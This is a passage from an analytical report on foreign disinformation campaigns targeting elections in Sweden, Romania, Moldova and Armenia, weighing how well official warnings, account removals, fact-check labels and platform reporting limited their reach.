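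There is little sign that the public warnings ended either campaign. In December 2023, nearly two years after the first rebuttals, Sörensen and Pamment still described the campaign against social services as "ongoing". On 17 August 2023, three weeks after Bohlin's warning, Sweden raised its terrorist threat level from three to four on a five-point scale. But the burnings were real and caused much of the anger, so it is impossible to say how much of the danger came from false claims about them.

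Before the 2026 election, the agency reported that influence aimed directly at Sweden over the previous year had been "significantly lower" than in 2022 and 2023. This is weak evidence that the agency's work deterred anyone, because Sweden joined NATO in March 2024, and a foreign power then had less to gain from turning Turkey against Sweden's membership. Better defences may also have contributed to the fall.

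### The forecast for 2026

The Psychological Defence Agency wrote before the election of 13 September 2026 that Swedish elections were "not currently a priority target" for Russian information influence. The national newspaper *Dagens Nyheter* reported this judgement on 14 May. The agency reasoned that Russia mainly wants to weaken support for Ukraine, and that it had less to gain from interfering in Sweden because Swedes broadly agree on that support. It still considered Russia the main threat to the election and warned that the situation could change rapidly.

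The Psychological Defence Agency's *Information influence targeting European elections in 2025* concludes that countries in Russia's immediate neighbourhood were particularly vulnerable. Norway was probably a closer guide to what Sweden should expect. Before the Norwegian vote of September 2025, Russia spread disinformation and divisive messages, and attackers overloaded websites with traffic. The agency reports that these attempts are not thought to have had any impact, but it gives no measurements.

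This forecast is hard to prove wrong because the agency did not say how much activity would make Sweden a priority. It would be consistent with ten fake videos aimed at Sweden, or with a hundred if France received a thousand. The forecast would have been easier to test if the agency had given a probability that, for example, a foreign operation would reach half a million genuine Swedish users.

### Fake videos in August

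On 18 August, 26 days before the vote, the pro-Russian operation Matryoshka published at least six videos aimed at the Swedish election. The Insider called it the operation's first known campaign against Sweden. One video claimed that German hackers had broken into BankID, the electronic identification system Swedes use, to influence the result. Another, with *Der Spiegel* branding, linked the prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, to companies that supposedly laundered drug money.

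Nazari and Smirnova write in *Illegal Russian influence operation continues to go unimpeded on X* that the volunteer group antibot4navalny and SVT, Sweden's public broadcaster, reported on the videos the next day. On 20 August the operators added a fake Euronews report claiming that Russian election interference was a myth spread by ruling parties. Anyone who believed it would have had a reason to dismiss the agency's warnings.

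Individual posts got between 133,000 and 211,000 views on X, but Nazari and Smirnova judged that the operation's own accounts had probably produced a substantial share of these views and that few real users had engaged. Their organisations reported the posts to X on the evening of 22 August. A day later X refused to act, saying the posts did not break Swedish rules on scams and fraud, although the complaint was not about scams or fraud. The posts were nevertheless gone by 24 August, six days after the first ones appeared and after the operation had peaked.

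Nazari and Smirnova also alerted the Swedish regulator for digital services, the electoral authorities and the parties under attack. They do not list the Psychological Defence Agency among those they told, but the electoral authorities could easily have passed the information on to it. The agency belongs to a permanent national network organised by the Election Authority, according to the Swedish Government's *Protecting the 2026 elections*.

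The operators returned with a second wave of dozens of fake videos and magazine covers. The Insider reports that the main targets were Kristersson and Gabriel Attal, a candidate in France's 2027 presidential election. On the whole, this supports the agency's forecast. The operators were interested in Sweden, but also in Germany and France, and the material seems to have reached few Swedes.

The agency had warned that threat actors could now use AI to make images and videos that spread widely without help from coordinated accounts. Matryoshka's videos fit this warning less well because they typically combined stock footage with captions and ominous music, and depended on coordinated accounts for much of their apparent reach.

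### More than 8,500 suspicious accounts

The day before the vote, news outlets reported a larger network. Alliance4Europe, a non-profit, and Trollrensics, which specialises in finding troll accounts, had found 8,505 X accounts based in Benin and active around Swedish politics. According to InternetUA's *Напередодні виборів у Швеції виявили мережу ботів* (2026), the accounts matched the known features of a network previously active around Dutch and Hungarian elections. Most followed only or almost only Swedish users. The next largest group of accounts was in Nigeria.

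The earlier elections show more clearly how the researchers recognised the network. Alliance4Europe's *Hungarian elections report CIB Network* (2026) describes dozens of accounts that copied the identity of one person, "Laurine Hayven". It also cites the Dutch broadcaster RTL Nieuws, which found 204 accounts with more than 50 fake followers each, including 161 whose followers were mostly fake. Trollrensics then noticed some of the same accounts in Hungary. These accounts boosted posts that favoured Russia or the prime minister, Viktor Orbán, according to Alliance4Europe's *Persistent Infrastructure and Cross-Border Influence Operations Targeting European Elections on X*.

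Thousands of people in Benin are unlikely to have independently decided to follow Swedish political accounts and almost nobody else, so this pattern is good evidence of coordination. An account in Benin that follows a Swedish politician is not suspicious by itself, and the pattern does not prove that all 8,505 accounts are fake.

Counts of this kind also depend heavily on the criteria. Faktisk.no, a Norwegian fact-checking organisation, reported on a similar study of Norwegian elections by the company Cyabra. Eskil Grendahl Sivertsen, an adviser at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, objected that Cyabra had not defined "bot", so nobody could verify its findings. The Swedish case is somewhat easier to check because outsiders can see whom an X account follows. Robert van der Noordaa of Trollrensics estimated that the whole network had at least 80,000 accounts, but that larger figure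 is much less certain because he based it on research in other countries. He said the team had run out of time to identify more accounts.

Nordlund (2026) reports in *Tusentals trollkonton i Afrika försöker påverka valet* that in Sweden the accounts mass-followed selected users, most of them right-leaning and a few left-leaning. Experts warned that this could affect which political issues became visible on social media. Thousands of extra followers make a user look more popular, and a platform's software may then recommend that user's posts to real people. Neither Nordlund nor InternetUA mentions AI-generated posts, and mass-following does not require any. It may be an easier way to gain attention than writing propaganda, because genuine Swedish users supply the content.

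It is unclear who paid for the network. Van der Noordaa thought the money was probably Russian. But the research team also described the network as commercial infrastructure that anyone could hire, so the customers may have changed from one election to the next. If Russia did pay, the agency may have underestimated Russian interest in Sweden, although renting followers is not necessarily expensive.

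The agency's advice about methods was better than its warning about AI videos. It had told people to expect botnets that make support for an opinion look stronger than it is, which is close to what the researchers described. But Trollrensics first recorded some of these accounts in 2024, and most voters could not read about the Swedish network until a day before the polls closed. The agency can use secret intelligence, so it may have known about the accounts earlier and not told the public. If so, it missed an opportunity to tell voters, and the users with fake followers, during the campaign.

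The election result does not help measure either operation's effect. The Insider reported that polls in August gave the left-wing parties a lead of about 10 percentage points. Euronews' *Thousands of suspicious accounts followed Swedish political voices, researchers say* (2026) describes their preliminary lead after the vote as narrow. Matryoshka had mainly attacked the governing parties, which did better than those polls suggested. The follower network mostly promoted right-leaning users, which is consistent with the narrower lead. But polls can be wrong, and voters change their minds during a campaign for many ordinary reasons.

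### Do the courses work?

The case study by Sörensen and Pamment is the most detailed evaluation of the agency's training, but it was not fully independent, because the agency's course coordinator set the question. By mid-2023 the agency had run 25 basic courses, two implementation courses and one advanced course. Sörensen and Pamment surveyed the 426 people who had taken part, and 107 replied.

Most respondents said they understood foreign influence and how to counter it better than before, and the test results were also good. Of the 27 who had taken the implementation course, 23 said they could write a report on a suspected operation and knew where to send it. This is encouraging because outsiders could test that skill, for example by giving participants an invented case, but the survey recorded only self-assessments.

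The effect on participants' workplaces was more mixed. About 78 percent agreed at least somewhat that they had been able to use what they learned to influence their organisation's work. But only half said the courses had contributed to a change in how the organisation countered influence operations, and 40 percent disagreed. Many of those who disagreed said that suitable arrangements already existed or that their organisation was developing new ones. Half of the 14 respondents who had taken the advanced course said they had drafted a plan for countering influence, which was the kind of result the course was meant to produce.

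The low response rate makes even these figures uncertain. If 78 percent of the 107 respondents influenced their organisations, that is about 83 people. If none of the other 319 participants did, the true share is

$$\frac{83}{426} \approx 0.19,$$

or 19 percent. If all of them did, it is 94 percent. Neither extreme is likely, but people who found a course useful are probably more willing to answer questions about it, so the true share may well be below 78 percent.

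The courses had also reached a narrow part of society. Central government bodies and municipalities accounted for 73 percent of participants, and private companies for only 2 percent. More than half of the respondents worked in communications and 2 percent were journalists, but none of the respondents came from a university or a non-profit organisation. Sörensen and Pamment attribute the shortage of companies partly to the agency's limited resources, and some respondents from business said their employers did not think they were required to do this work.

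The survey had no earlier measurements or comparison group, so it cannot show whether the courses made participants, let alone the wider public, better at resisting a foreign campaign. Sörensen and Pamment acknowledged that the war in Ukraine and training by other institutions could have caused some of the improvement. They recommended that the agency set long-term goals for its teaching and have a third party help evaluate the courses regularly. The government's instructions contain no measurable targets, so the agency has to decide what a successful course should achieve.

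## Did warnings come in time in Romania, Moldova and Armenia?

Romania's voters got their warning too late. The intelligence services' evidence became public on 4 December 2024, ten days after the first round of the presidential election, and the Constitutional Court annulled the vote two days later. Officials warned of Russian interference months before Moldova's parliamentary election in September 2025 and Armenia's in June 2026, and governments that wanted closer ties with the EU won both. This contrast is limited evidence that early warnings work, because the Moldovan and Armenian authorities also detained people and knew roughly what to expect.

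### Romania before and after the first round

Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, entered the race in October 2024 and declared a campaign budget of zero. He campaigned almost entirely online, mostly on TikTok, which has nearly 9 million users in Romania, a country of 19 million people. These details come from VIGINUM's *Manipularea algoritmilor și instrumentalizarea influencerilor* (2025). The French unit reviewed the election, mostly using other people's findings, to see whether the same could happen in France.

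| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 October–5 November | Polls put Georgescu below 1 percent |
| 11 November | A network of about 25,000 TikTok accounts becomes fully active |
| 15–20 November | Polls put Georgescu sixth, with 6.2 percent |
| 20 November | The Central Electoral Bureau orders the removal of unlabelled Georgescu material |
| 20–21 November | Polls put Georgescu at 10.6 percent |
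| 21 November, 08:00 | The electoral authority sends the order to TikTok |
| 22 November, 13:47 | TikTok confirms that it has blocked the posts in Romania |
| 24 November | Georgescu wins the first round with 22.94 percent |
| 28 November | The intelligence services brief the defence council, and the court orders a recount |
| 2 December | The court confirms the result |
| 4 December | President Klaus Iohannis declassifies the intelligence |
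| 6 December | The court annuls the election |

Most of the dates before the vote come from the Romanian Intelligence Service's *Note No. 1 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense* (2024), and most of the later ones from the Venice Commission (2025), the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law.

Polls showed Georgescu rising very quickly. But even in the last poll, his support was less than half the share he won, so few people had reason to expect him to come first.

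Romanian officials acted against Georgescu's videos before the vote, but over a labelling offence. Election material in Romania must carry a code identifying the person responsible for the campaign's finances, and the videos had none. TikTok took almost 30 hours to confirm that it had blocked them, and according to the Romanian Intelligence Service, Romanians could still see them on election day. The service also complained that TikTok had treated posts promoting Georgescu as entertainment while heavily filtering those of his rivals. TikTok denied treating him differently and said that those posting political content were responsible for labelling it.

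TikTok had some reason to look harder, because it had first noticed a campaign for Georgescu in 2020 and judged it suspicious in 2021, according to the intelligence service. The Institute for the Study of War reports that a TikTok official told the European Parliament on 3 December that the company had removed 66,000 fake accounts and 10 million fake followers before the first round. Yet the pro-Georgescu network that TikTok announced that month had only 78 accounts and 1,781 followers, and EDMO notes that it was based mainly in Romania.

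The intelligence services are harder to judge because the domestic service's two declassified notes do not record when it first noticed the surge. Either it noticed before 24 November and failed to warn the public, or it failed to detect the campaign in time.

Romania's defence council issued a statement on 28 November. Romania Insider's *Romanian authorities reveal massive financing for pro-Russian presidential candidate Calin Georgescu* quotes its claims that cyberattacks had been aimed at influencing the election and that TikTok had favoured one candidate. But the evidence stayed secret for six more days, during which the court confirmed the result and officials prepared for a runoff on 8 December.

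### How the TikTok surge worked

Georgescu's promoters tried to make TikTok's recommendation system treat him as a trend. They used a Telegram channel created in June to distribute finished videos and tell subscribers to alter them slightly, so that TikTok would classify them as original. Supporters also used recommended hashtags and emoji to praise him under popular posts, including those of other candidates. As more comments linked his name to popular subjects, TikTok showed his videos to people who had been watching other content. The hashtag #calingeorgescu drew 73.2 million views in a week.

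The channel had only 1,088 subscribers on election day and 5,005 a week later. It can't have directed all 25,000 accounts by itself, though other Telegram groups and Discord channels also took part.

A second part of the surge involved more than 100 influencers, who together had over 8 million followers. Clients paid them through FameUp, a Romanian marketing platform, to make videos about voting and the qualities of an ideal president. The rate was about €78 for an influencer with 20,000 followers. The scripts named no candidate, but other accounts filled the comments with praise for Georgescu. VIGINUM concluded that the influencers had not known what they were part of.

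The buyer may not have been working for Georgescu either. In December 2024 the Romanian news site Snoop reported that tax inspectors had traced the money for the influencer campaign to the National Liberal Party, which had its own candidate. If so, Georgescu's supporters may have taken advantage of a rival's advertising.

A third part was money for influencers who openly supported Georgescu. Bogdan Peșchir, a Romanian programmer with links to cryptocurrency companies, gave at least $381,000 to these influencers through TikTok's donation system in the month before the vote.

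### How much of it was foreign, coordinated or AI-generated?

The evidence of coordination is strong, but much of it points to real people. TikTok told the authorities it had found 1,183 accounts that put the same hashtag on all their videos. Only 76 existed solely to promote Georgescu, and most of the others belonged to people who had posted voluntarily. The Romanian Intelligence Service's *Note No. 2 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense* (2024) reports TikTok's view that the participants were basically "coordinated volunteers" and that nobody had used bot farms on the platform.

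The intelligence service treated the lack of shared IP addresses among the 25,000 accounts as a deliberate technique. It may have been, but accounts belonging to 25,000 different people would also mostly have separate addresses. TikTok later removed a network of 27,199 fake accounts that mainly promoted the far-right party AUR, which had its own candidate, and to a lesser extent Georgescu.

There is little public evidence of a foreign sponsor. Agerpres' *Foreign Ministry after CSAT document declassification* (2024) reports that Romania's foreign ministry spoke of "unprecedented and significant foreign interference". The Romanian Foreign Intelligence Service's declassified *Analysis of national security risks* (2024) describes Russia's past interference elsewhere. That history is a good reason to suspect Russia, but it is not evidence about Georgescu's campaign.

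The domestic service also counted more than 85,000 cyberattacks on election systems. It thought their scale and methods were typical of a state-sponsored attacker, but had no clear data on who was responsible or whether the attacks had affected the election. Even identifying the attacker would not show who promoted Georgescu on TikTok.

The best-documented foreign link begins with FA Agency, a supposedly South African company that had offered influencers €1,000 to post a video. *Le Monde* found that it was a front for the Polish branch of a marketing company for online casinos. VIGINUM then found technical connections between that company and Zlodei, a Ukrainian advertising agency whose head has publicly supported Ukraine against Russia. Somebody may have hired these companies to hide a Russian client, but VIGINUM could not identify the sponsor. The link would probably satisfy the French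 condition that a foreign actor took part, but it does not point to a state.

AI-generated content seems to have played little or no part. The domestic service's notes describe no AI-made material, and VIGINUM discusses it only in connection with unrelated English- and French-language accounts. Romania's Constitutional Court mentioned AI in its ruling, according to OSW's *Romania* (2024), but the judges may have been thinking of TikTok's recommendation system.

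Romania therefore failed to give a timely warning about methods that existed before generative AI. According to the second note, accounts promoting Georgescu even posted identical messages. The difficulty was interpreting the repetition, since genuine campaign volunteers also copy and paste, and better detectors of AI content would not have helped with that.

### Should the court have annulled the election?

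The court unanimously cancelled the whole electoral process, not just the first round. Romanians abroad were already voting in the runoff when it announced the decision, according to International IDEA's *Constitutional Court annuls presidential election* (2024).

Georgescu and his allies called the annulment a judicial coup. Even his pro-Western opponent in the runoff, Elena Lasconi, called it a "trampling of democracy", according to PISM's *Constitutional Court Nullifies Romania's Presidential Election*. Brussels Signal's opinion article *Zero evidence* (2025) argues that the declassified reports contained no evidence of Russian interference. This is largely true of the two domestic notes.

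The court's defenders can argue that the ruling did not depend on Russian involvement, because the judges also relied on undeclared funding and unequal treatment of the candidates. Georgescu had declared no spending, while one supporter had paid hundreds of thousands of dollars to people promoting him, which would be a serious problem even if all the money came from Romania.

VSquare raises a harder objection, that neither the court nor the intelligence services showed how many votes the campaign had changed. But as Brillant told French deputies, there is no reliable way to measure such an effect, so a court that required proof of it could never annul an election over a covert campaign. Without that requirement, though, almost any losing side could seek an annulment by pointing to suspicious accounts. The gap between first and second place and the amount of undeclared money would at least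 give judges a firmer basis for a decision.

The court's procedure was also weak. The court annulled the election on its own initiative, only four days after confirming the result, and relied on intelligence notes that nobody had tested in a hearing. The Venice Commission advised that courts should set out the violations and evidence precisely and not annul an election on classified intelligence alone. Romania had made its notes public, but only shortly before the ruling.

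Later criminal cases have supported the complaint about money more than the claim of foreign control. VSquare reports that prosecutors charged Peșchir with 265 counts of voter bribery totalling $879,000. They charged Georgescu with six offences, none connected with the TikTok campaign.

The rerun took place in May 2025 without Georgescu, whose candidacy the authorities had refused. In the five weeks before the vote, Democracy Reporting International's *323 murky accounts and one denied candidacy* found 323 TikTok accounts impersonating candidates or parties. The pro-European Nicușor Dan won with just over 53 percent (EDMO, 2025), and this time the result stood.

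Roche told French deputies that his basic concern was to avoid "the Romanian situation", in which foreign actors affect the debate so much that a judge has to annul a presidential election. An earlier warning might have made Romania's annulment unnecessary. The electoral bureau knew about the unlabelled videos four days before the vote and could easily have asked how a candidate with no budget was paying for them.

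### Moldova prepared for interference

Moldova went into its 28 September 2025 vote expecting Russian interference. Bruno Fuchs, who chairs the French parliament's foreign affairs committee, cited an estimate that Russian influence had affected 300,000 to 350,000 of 1.5 million votes in earlier voting there, or at least a fifth. He mentioned vote buying and pressure as well as disinformation, so the estimate does not measure the effect of online campaigns alone.

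Moldova's government had set up a Centre for Strategic Communication and Countering Disinformation in 2023 to coordinate its messages and response. President Maia Sandu publicly warned of Russian plans to interfere at the end of July, about two months before the vote. Roche said in evidence to the Assemblée nationale that Moldova, Romania and Georgia had all asked VIGINUM for its expertise.

The EU sent a team of around 20 people to Chișinău, Moldova's capital. *EU eyes mission to "shield Armenia vote"* (2026) describes the team's task as helping the authorities detect Russian disinformation on social media early and respond to it. The EU sends these hybrid rapid response teams only where a government has asked for them. They resemble visiting advisers more than a European VIGINUM, and 20 people could hardly monitor a whole election alone.

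AI was more prominent in Moldova than in Romania. The EEAS cites the Moldovan elections as a leading example of the use of AI-assisted videos to impersonate particular people. The Psychological Defence Agency found that presenting forged documents, voice recordings and deepfakes as leaks was a particularly common tactic. Matryoshka had targeted Moldova since April, and Storm-1516's activity peaked in September. The EEAS recorded 94 incidents against Moldova in 2025, more than against any country except Ukraine and France.

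Much of this material may never have reached Moldovan voters, however. The EEAS found that attacks on the Moldovan and Armenian leaders often appeared in Western European languages rather than Romanian, Armenian or Russian. It concluded that the operators also wanted to turn other Europeans against the two governments, an aim that warnings to Moldovan voters do little to counter.

The authorities did much more than issue warnings. On 22 September, six days before the vote, police carried out about 250 searches and detained 74 people over an alleged Russian-backed plan for riots. In the last days of the campaign, the election commission excluded two pro-Russian parties over suspected illegal funding.

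Sandu's party won just over 50 percent of the vote and kept its majority, with 55 of the 101 seats. This is weak evidence that countering disinformation worked. Suppose the party had an 85 percent chance of winning if the work against disinformation was effective, and a 75 percent chance if it was not. Someone who had thought the two possibilities equally likely should, after the victory, put the chance that the work was effective at

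$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.85}{0.5 \times 0.85 + 0.5 \times 0.75} \approx 0.53,$$

or 53 percent, barely more than before. The same reasoning applies to a defeat, which would not have proved that the work failed. Even if outside observers could show that the state's response as a whole had helped, they would still have to separate the warnings from the raids, the exclusion of two parties and voters' ordinary reasons for choosing a government.

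### Did the EEAS correctly forecast Armenia?

In March 2026 the EEAS predicted that Armenia would be one of Russia's main targets until the country's parliamentary election on 7 June. It expected Russian operations to use infrastructure comparable to what they had used in Moldova. The EEAS report mistakenly calls Moldova's September 2025 vote presidential.

The prediction rested on activity that analysts could already see. Storm-1516 began to focus on Armenia in April 2025, more than a year before the vote. That month, according to EPDE's *Countering Foreign Influence Operations in Armenia* (2026), the Kremlin put Sergei Kiriyenko in charge of advancing Russian interests there. Kiriyenko, a senior presidential official, had done similar work on Moldova. After Moldova voted, Storm-1516 and Matryoshka turned mostly to Armenia. They accused Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan of corruption, exploiting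 minors and obeying foreign powers, much as they had accused Sandu.

The forecast was broadly right. RUSI's *Armenia's Election* concludes that Moscow used a similar strategy to the one it had used in other former Soviet states, and *Armenian election campaign features rampant Russian disinformation* describes the disinformation as rampant. But the forecast was fairly easy to make, because the EEAS was predicting that operations already under way would continue until the election. A harder forecast would have predicted the number of incidents or named the false stories likely to appear in the last week, so that officials could have prepared answers.

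Kallas had also made the prediction publicly in December 2025. She said the networks seen in Moldova were active in Armenia and that "the playbook is identical", according to Kyiv Post's *EU to Send Hybrid Rapid Response Team to Armenia Ahead of Elections*. The EU had set aside €15 million to make Armenia more resilient. Armenia's foreign intelligence service described hybrid attacks in its annual report but did not name the countries behind them, according to JAMnews' *Armenia under pressure from hybrid attacks*. The service may have lacked proof, or the government may not have wanted to accuse Russia openly.

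The Armenian nonprofit newsroom media.am also tracked misinformation during the campaign, and its editor, Gegham Vardanyan, insisted that the misinformation was affecting people. Vardanyan was well placed to see what was circulating, but his claim about its effect was a judgement rather than a measured result.

European help came more slowly than the forecast. Armenia requested a hybrid rapid response team on 13 February 2026, and Kallas announced on 16 March that the EU would send one. Caliber.Az's *EU deploys rapid response team to Armenia ahead of parliamentary elections* (2026) reported that the team would arrive in late March or early April and stay for 10 to 15 days. On that schedule, it could have trained officials and suggested procedures, but it would have left more than six weeks before the vote and missed the last weeks, when the EEAS expects attacks on the voting process.

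A separate EU Cyber Rapid Response Team did stay through election day. Its experts, who came from eight member states including Romania, deal with attacks on computer systems. The Latvian Ministry of Defence's *EU Cyber Rapid Response Team concludes deployment* (2026) calls the deployment the largest such mission so far and reports that it ended on 10 June. The EU also planned a longer civilian mission to advise Armenian institutions on hybrid threats, but appointed its head only on 11 June, four days after the vote, according to JAMnews' *New EU mission in Armenia to help address post-election risks*.

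The Armenian government responded to the disinformation with voter education videos. It also arrested people connected with pro-Russian opposition movements on suspicion of election bribery, and in May it detained the opposition politician Andranik Tevanyan on suspicion of spying for Russia. Some of these suspicions may be well founded, but a government that investigates its opponents during a campaign benefits from finding wrongdoing, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it is defending the election or abusing its power.

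The EU's involvement raised similar doubts. Oragark's *EU Plans Election Team Deployment Spark Opposition Alarm in Armenia* reports that opposition figures feared the planned team might help manipulate the vote. Publishing what such a team advised and whom it met would be a reasonable way to address these fears.

Pashinyan won, but with a weakened mandate. As in Moldova, the victory reveals little about whether the warnings worked.

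### The three elections compared

| | Romania, 2024 | Moldova, 2025 | Armenia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public warning | Statement 4 days after the first round, evidence after 10 | About two months before | About six months before |
| Main powers used | Order to remove unlabelled posts, then annulment | Searches, detentions and the exclusion of two parties | Arrests over alleged bribery and spying |
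| Platform cooperation | TikTok blocked some posts, but officials disputed how well | TikTok disrupted more than 13,000 accounts | Unclear |
| Result | Annulled, then a pro-European win in the rerun | Pro-European majority | Pashinyan won with a weakened mandate |

Moldova and Armenia had much more warning, but their task was also different. In their parliamentary elections, the main parties were familiar and Russia's preferences were well known. Romania had to spot Călin Georgescu, an obscure presidential candidate who rose from almost nothing in two weeks, with help from many real supporters. A unit that follows Storm-1516 and Matryoshka closely could have done well in Moldova and still missed him.

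The governments' positions also differed. In Moldova and Armenia, the leaders under attack were in office and could direct ministries to respond. They could also learn from Romania, where a court annulled the presidential election after a late warning. Romania had no recent European case like this to learn from.

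## Do exposure, account removal and sanctions stop campaigns?

Exposure, account removal and sanctions have not permanently stopped any of the main Russian campaigns. Storm-1516 and Matryoshka were still active in August 2026, long after governments and researchers had exposed them, and Doppelganger continued through 2025 despite EU sanctions. But a response can reduce the number of people who see or believe a particular fake, and there is good experimental evidence that warning labels do this. How much a response helps depends heavily on how soon it comes.

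### Removing accounts and websites

Removal cuts material off from its audience and makes the operators rebuild. Brillant gave deputies an example in April, according to the Assemblée nationale. John Mark Dougan's part of Storm-1516 had created nearly 120 fake local news sites for France since the summer of 2025. They mostly carried harmless local stories, mixed with some criticism of the government or a mayor. VIGINUM reported the sites to AFNIC, the .fr registry, which emailed the supposed owners. In 99 percent of cases they did not answer, and AFNIC suspended the sites. The process takes about six days.

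Six days may be soon enough if the operators are still filling a site with harmless news before using it, but it is much too slow once a story is spreading fast. Storm-1516's fake article linking President Macron to Jeffrey Epstein had over a million views on the day it appeared.

Websites are also easy to replace, because a domain name costs a few euros and a language model can refill the pages. An account with a genuine following is harder to rebuild, so losing its paid influencers would probably hurt Storm-1516 more than losing another hundred websites. But the influencers are real people, and a platform may have no grounds for suspending them.

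Operators often try to return. In 2025 Meta disrupted two campaigns aimed at Africa that used hired local people, probably working for clients in Russia. The EEAS reports that the operators had tried to get around Meta's checks on political advertising and used fake accounts to continue after the first removals.

### Six hours or ten weeks

A simple formula shows how much a late response can still achieve. If attention to a post halves every $h$ hours, the share of views still to come after $t$ hours is

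$$2^{-t/h}.$$

*The Half-Life of a Tweet* (Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan, 2023) estimated $h$ for Twitter from repeated checks of each post's view count. The median post got half its views in about 80 minutes. With that half-life, the share still to come after six hours is $2^{-4.5}$, or about 4 percent.

The table compares that post with two invented cases: a video that circulates for days and a story that websites and influencers keep spreading for weeks. VIGINUM needs roughly six hours to link an operation to a known set and roughly ten weeks to link one to a new set.

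| Half-life | Still to come after 6 hours | After 6 days | After 10 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 minutes (median tweet) | 4% | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| 1 day | 84% | 2% | Almost nothing |
| 1 week | 98% | 55% | 0.1% |

Even a six-hour response to an ordinary post on X comes after the post has received nearly all its views. For the longer-lived material, a six-hour response can prevent most of the views. Ten weeks is too late in all three cases. However, VIGINUM can report fake accounts before it finishes tracing them, so a platform need not wait ten weeks to act.

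Real attention does not fall this smoothly. An influencer can repost a video a week later and give it a new audience. Storm-1516 relies on this when it pays influencers. The relevant half-life is therefore that of the story, which may be much longer than that of any single post.

A late response can also protect people from the next operation. Suppose VIGINUM takes ten weeks to trace a new set whose material has a half-life of one day. Tracing it prevents almost no views of the first operation. But if the operators reuse their servers and accounts, VIGINUM may recognise their second operation in six hours, when 84 percent of the views are still to come.

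Action can sometimes come even earlier. Anne-Sophie Dhiver, VIGINUM's deputy head, told deputies in May 2026 that knowing a set's infrastructure lets the unit spot new sites and domain names, in some cases before the operators have begun to promote them (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 69*, 2026). If AFNIC or a hosting company acts at that point, it does so before the sites have had any views.

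### What corrections and advance warnings achieve

The best evidence on corrections concerns labels that fact-checkers attach to false posts. Martel and Rand's study in *Nature Human Behaviour* combined 21 experiments with 14,133 participants. Participants rated true and false news posts, and the researchers randomly assigned some to see warning labels on most of the false ones. The labels reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6 percent and sharing of them by 24.7 percent. They also worked, though less well, on people who distrusted fact-checkers.

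These are relative reductions. If 40 percent of readers would believe a headline without a label, about 29 percent would believe it with one. That is a substantial effect for a line of text, but most of the readers who would have believed the headline without a label still believe it.

Participants in these experiments saw the label together with the post, but on a real platform many people see the post first. Labeling posts sooner could therefore easily reduce belief more than improving the wording. If a label appears on a median tweet after six hours, only 4 percent of views include the warning, so belief falls by about 0.04 × 27.6, or 1 percent, overall. For material with a half-life of one day, a label added after six hours would reduce belief by about 23 percent.

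X relies mostly on Community Notes. Users write the notes, and X shows one only when raters who usually disagree with each other agree that it is helpful. *Recurrent and prominent systemic risks in the EU* (2026), a working paper by the EFCSN, a European association of fact-checkers, cites a finding that notes appear on average 65.7 hours after the post. By then an ordinary post has finished spreading. Fewer than 12 percent of proposed notes ever become visible.

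In Meta's European programme, professional fact-checkers rate posts and Meta applies the ratings to copies. Meta reports that in about six months Facebook used 150,000 fact-checking articles to label around 35 million posts in the EU, or more than 200 posts per article. Even when a fact-check comes too late for the first post, Meta can therefore still label copies in time. Meta also reports that users abandoned between 53 and 62 percent of attempts to share fact-checked content. This figure is harder to interpret because some users would have changed their minds anyway, and Meta gives no comparison with unlabelled posts.

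The European Fact-Checking Standards Network reports that Meta cut the number of fact-checks it will pay for in Europe by about 25 percent on average for 2026. The network has an interest in the matter, since Meta pays many of its members. If the report is accurate, Meta is reducing one of the few responses with experimental support.

People can also be warned before they encounter a fake. In *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), Roozenbeek and colleagues made short videos explaining manipulation techniques such as scapegoating and false dichotomies. In their largest test, they showed the videos as advertisements on YouTube and gave viewers a one-question quiz within a day. Across 22,632 users, those who had seen a video recognised the technique about 5 percent more often than those who had not.

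That is a small effect, but the videos are cheap to show to millions of people and do not require anyone to predict the next fake. The quiz measured whether people could name a technique the next day, not whether they would resist a campaign months later or vote differently. The warnings that governments gave before the Moldovan and Armenian elections are even harder to assess, because everyone in each country could hear them, which left no comparison group.

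### Exposure and official replies

When VIGINUM publishes a technical report, platforms and registries learn which accounts and sites to look for, and journalists can investigate the companies involved. A report can also help justify sanctions. The EEAS adds that exposure may discourage advertisers from funding a site, but accepts that "exposure alone does not stop operations".

Exposure probably works better against people who need to stay hidden. Press coverage led the operators of Rokh Solis to delete most of their main personas, and the website of the suspected contractor, Blackcore, later disappeared. A contractor that sells secrecy loses business when newspapers name it. The people behind Storm-1516 seem to have less to lose, because their sponsor is a state that already denies involvement and Dougan lives in Russia.

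A contractor that disappears has not necessarily stopped, because it can return under another name. Some of the Rokh Solis accounts on Facebook had already been renamed by June.

France's Foreign Ministry answers hostile claims through an account called French Response, which it opened on X in September 2025 and later extended to TikTok. By May 2026 the account had more than 200,000 followers on X, and most of its audience was abroad. Emmanuel Lebrun-Damiens, the ministry's head of communications, told deputies that the account sometimes uses irony, partly to suit social media and partly to calm disputes. Embassies also reply from their own accounts, which he said is often the most effective way to reach a particular country's public.

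Lebrun-Damiens said that some replies had led to the withdrawal of the content they answered, but he did not say how often this had happened or who had withdrawn the content. A large following shows that people notice the account, but not that the people who believed the original claim read the reply or changed their minds.

One advantage of official replies is that they can answer material no platform would remove. In the weeks before a Franco-African summit in Nairobi, the ministry noticed genuine accounts in English-speaking African countries suggesting that France was preparing coups. Nobody was artificially amplifying them, so there was nothing to report to a platform, and VIGINUM's methods would not have applied.

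### How platforms respond to reports

The clearest figures on how platforms handle reports come from the Rapid Response System, which fact-checkers and civil society groups use to flag urgent election content. EDMO, which helped set up the system, assessed how it was used before the June 2024 European elections. Participants sent seven reports to Meta, six to YouTube and five to TikTok, and the platforms answered all 18.

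| What the platforms did | Reports |
|---|---|
| Removed or banned some or all of the content or accounts | 12 |
| Found no breach of their rules | 3 |
| Added a label | 2 |
| Added a label and took other measures | 1 |

X had not signed the code behind the system, so EDMO contacted it separately. X removed some of the content after two of four reports and did not act on the other two.

Answering every report shows that a platform is cooperating, but 18 reports is very few for an election in 27 countries. EDMO also does not say how long each answer took, which matters most for urgent content. No major disinformation incident occurred in the last days before the vote, so the system did not face a serious test.

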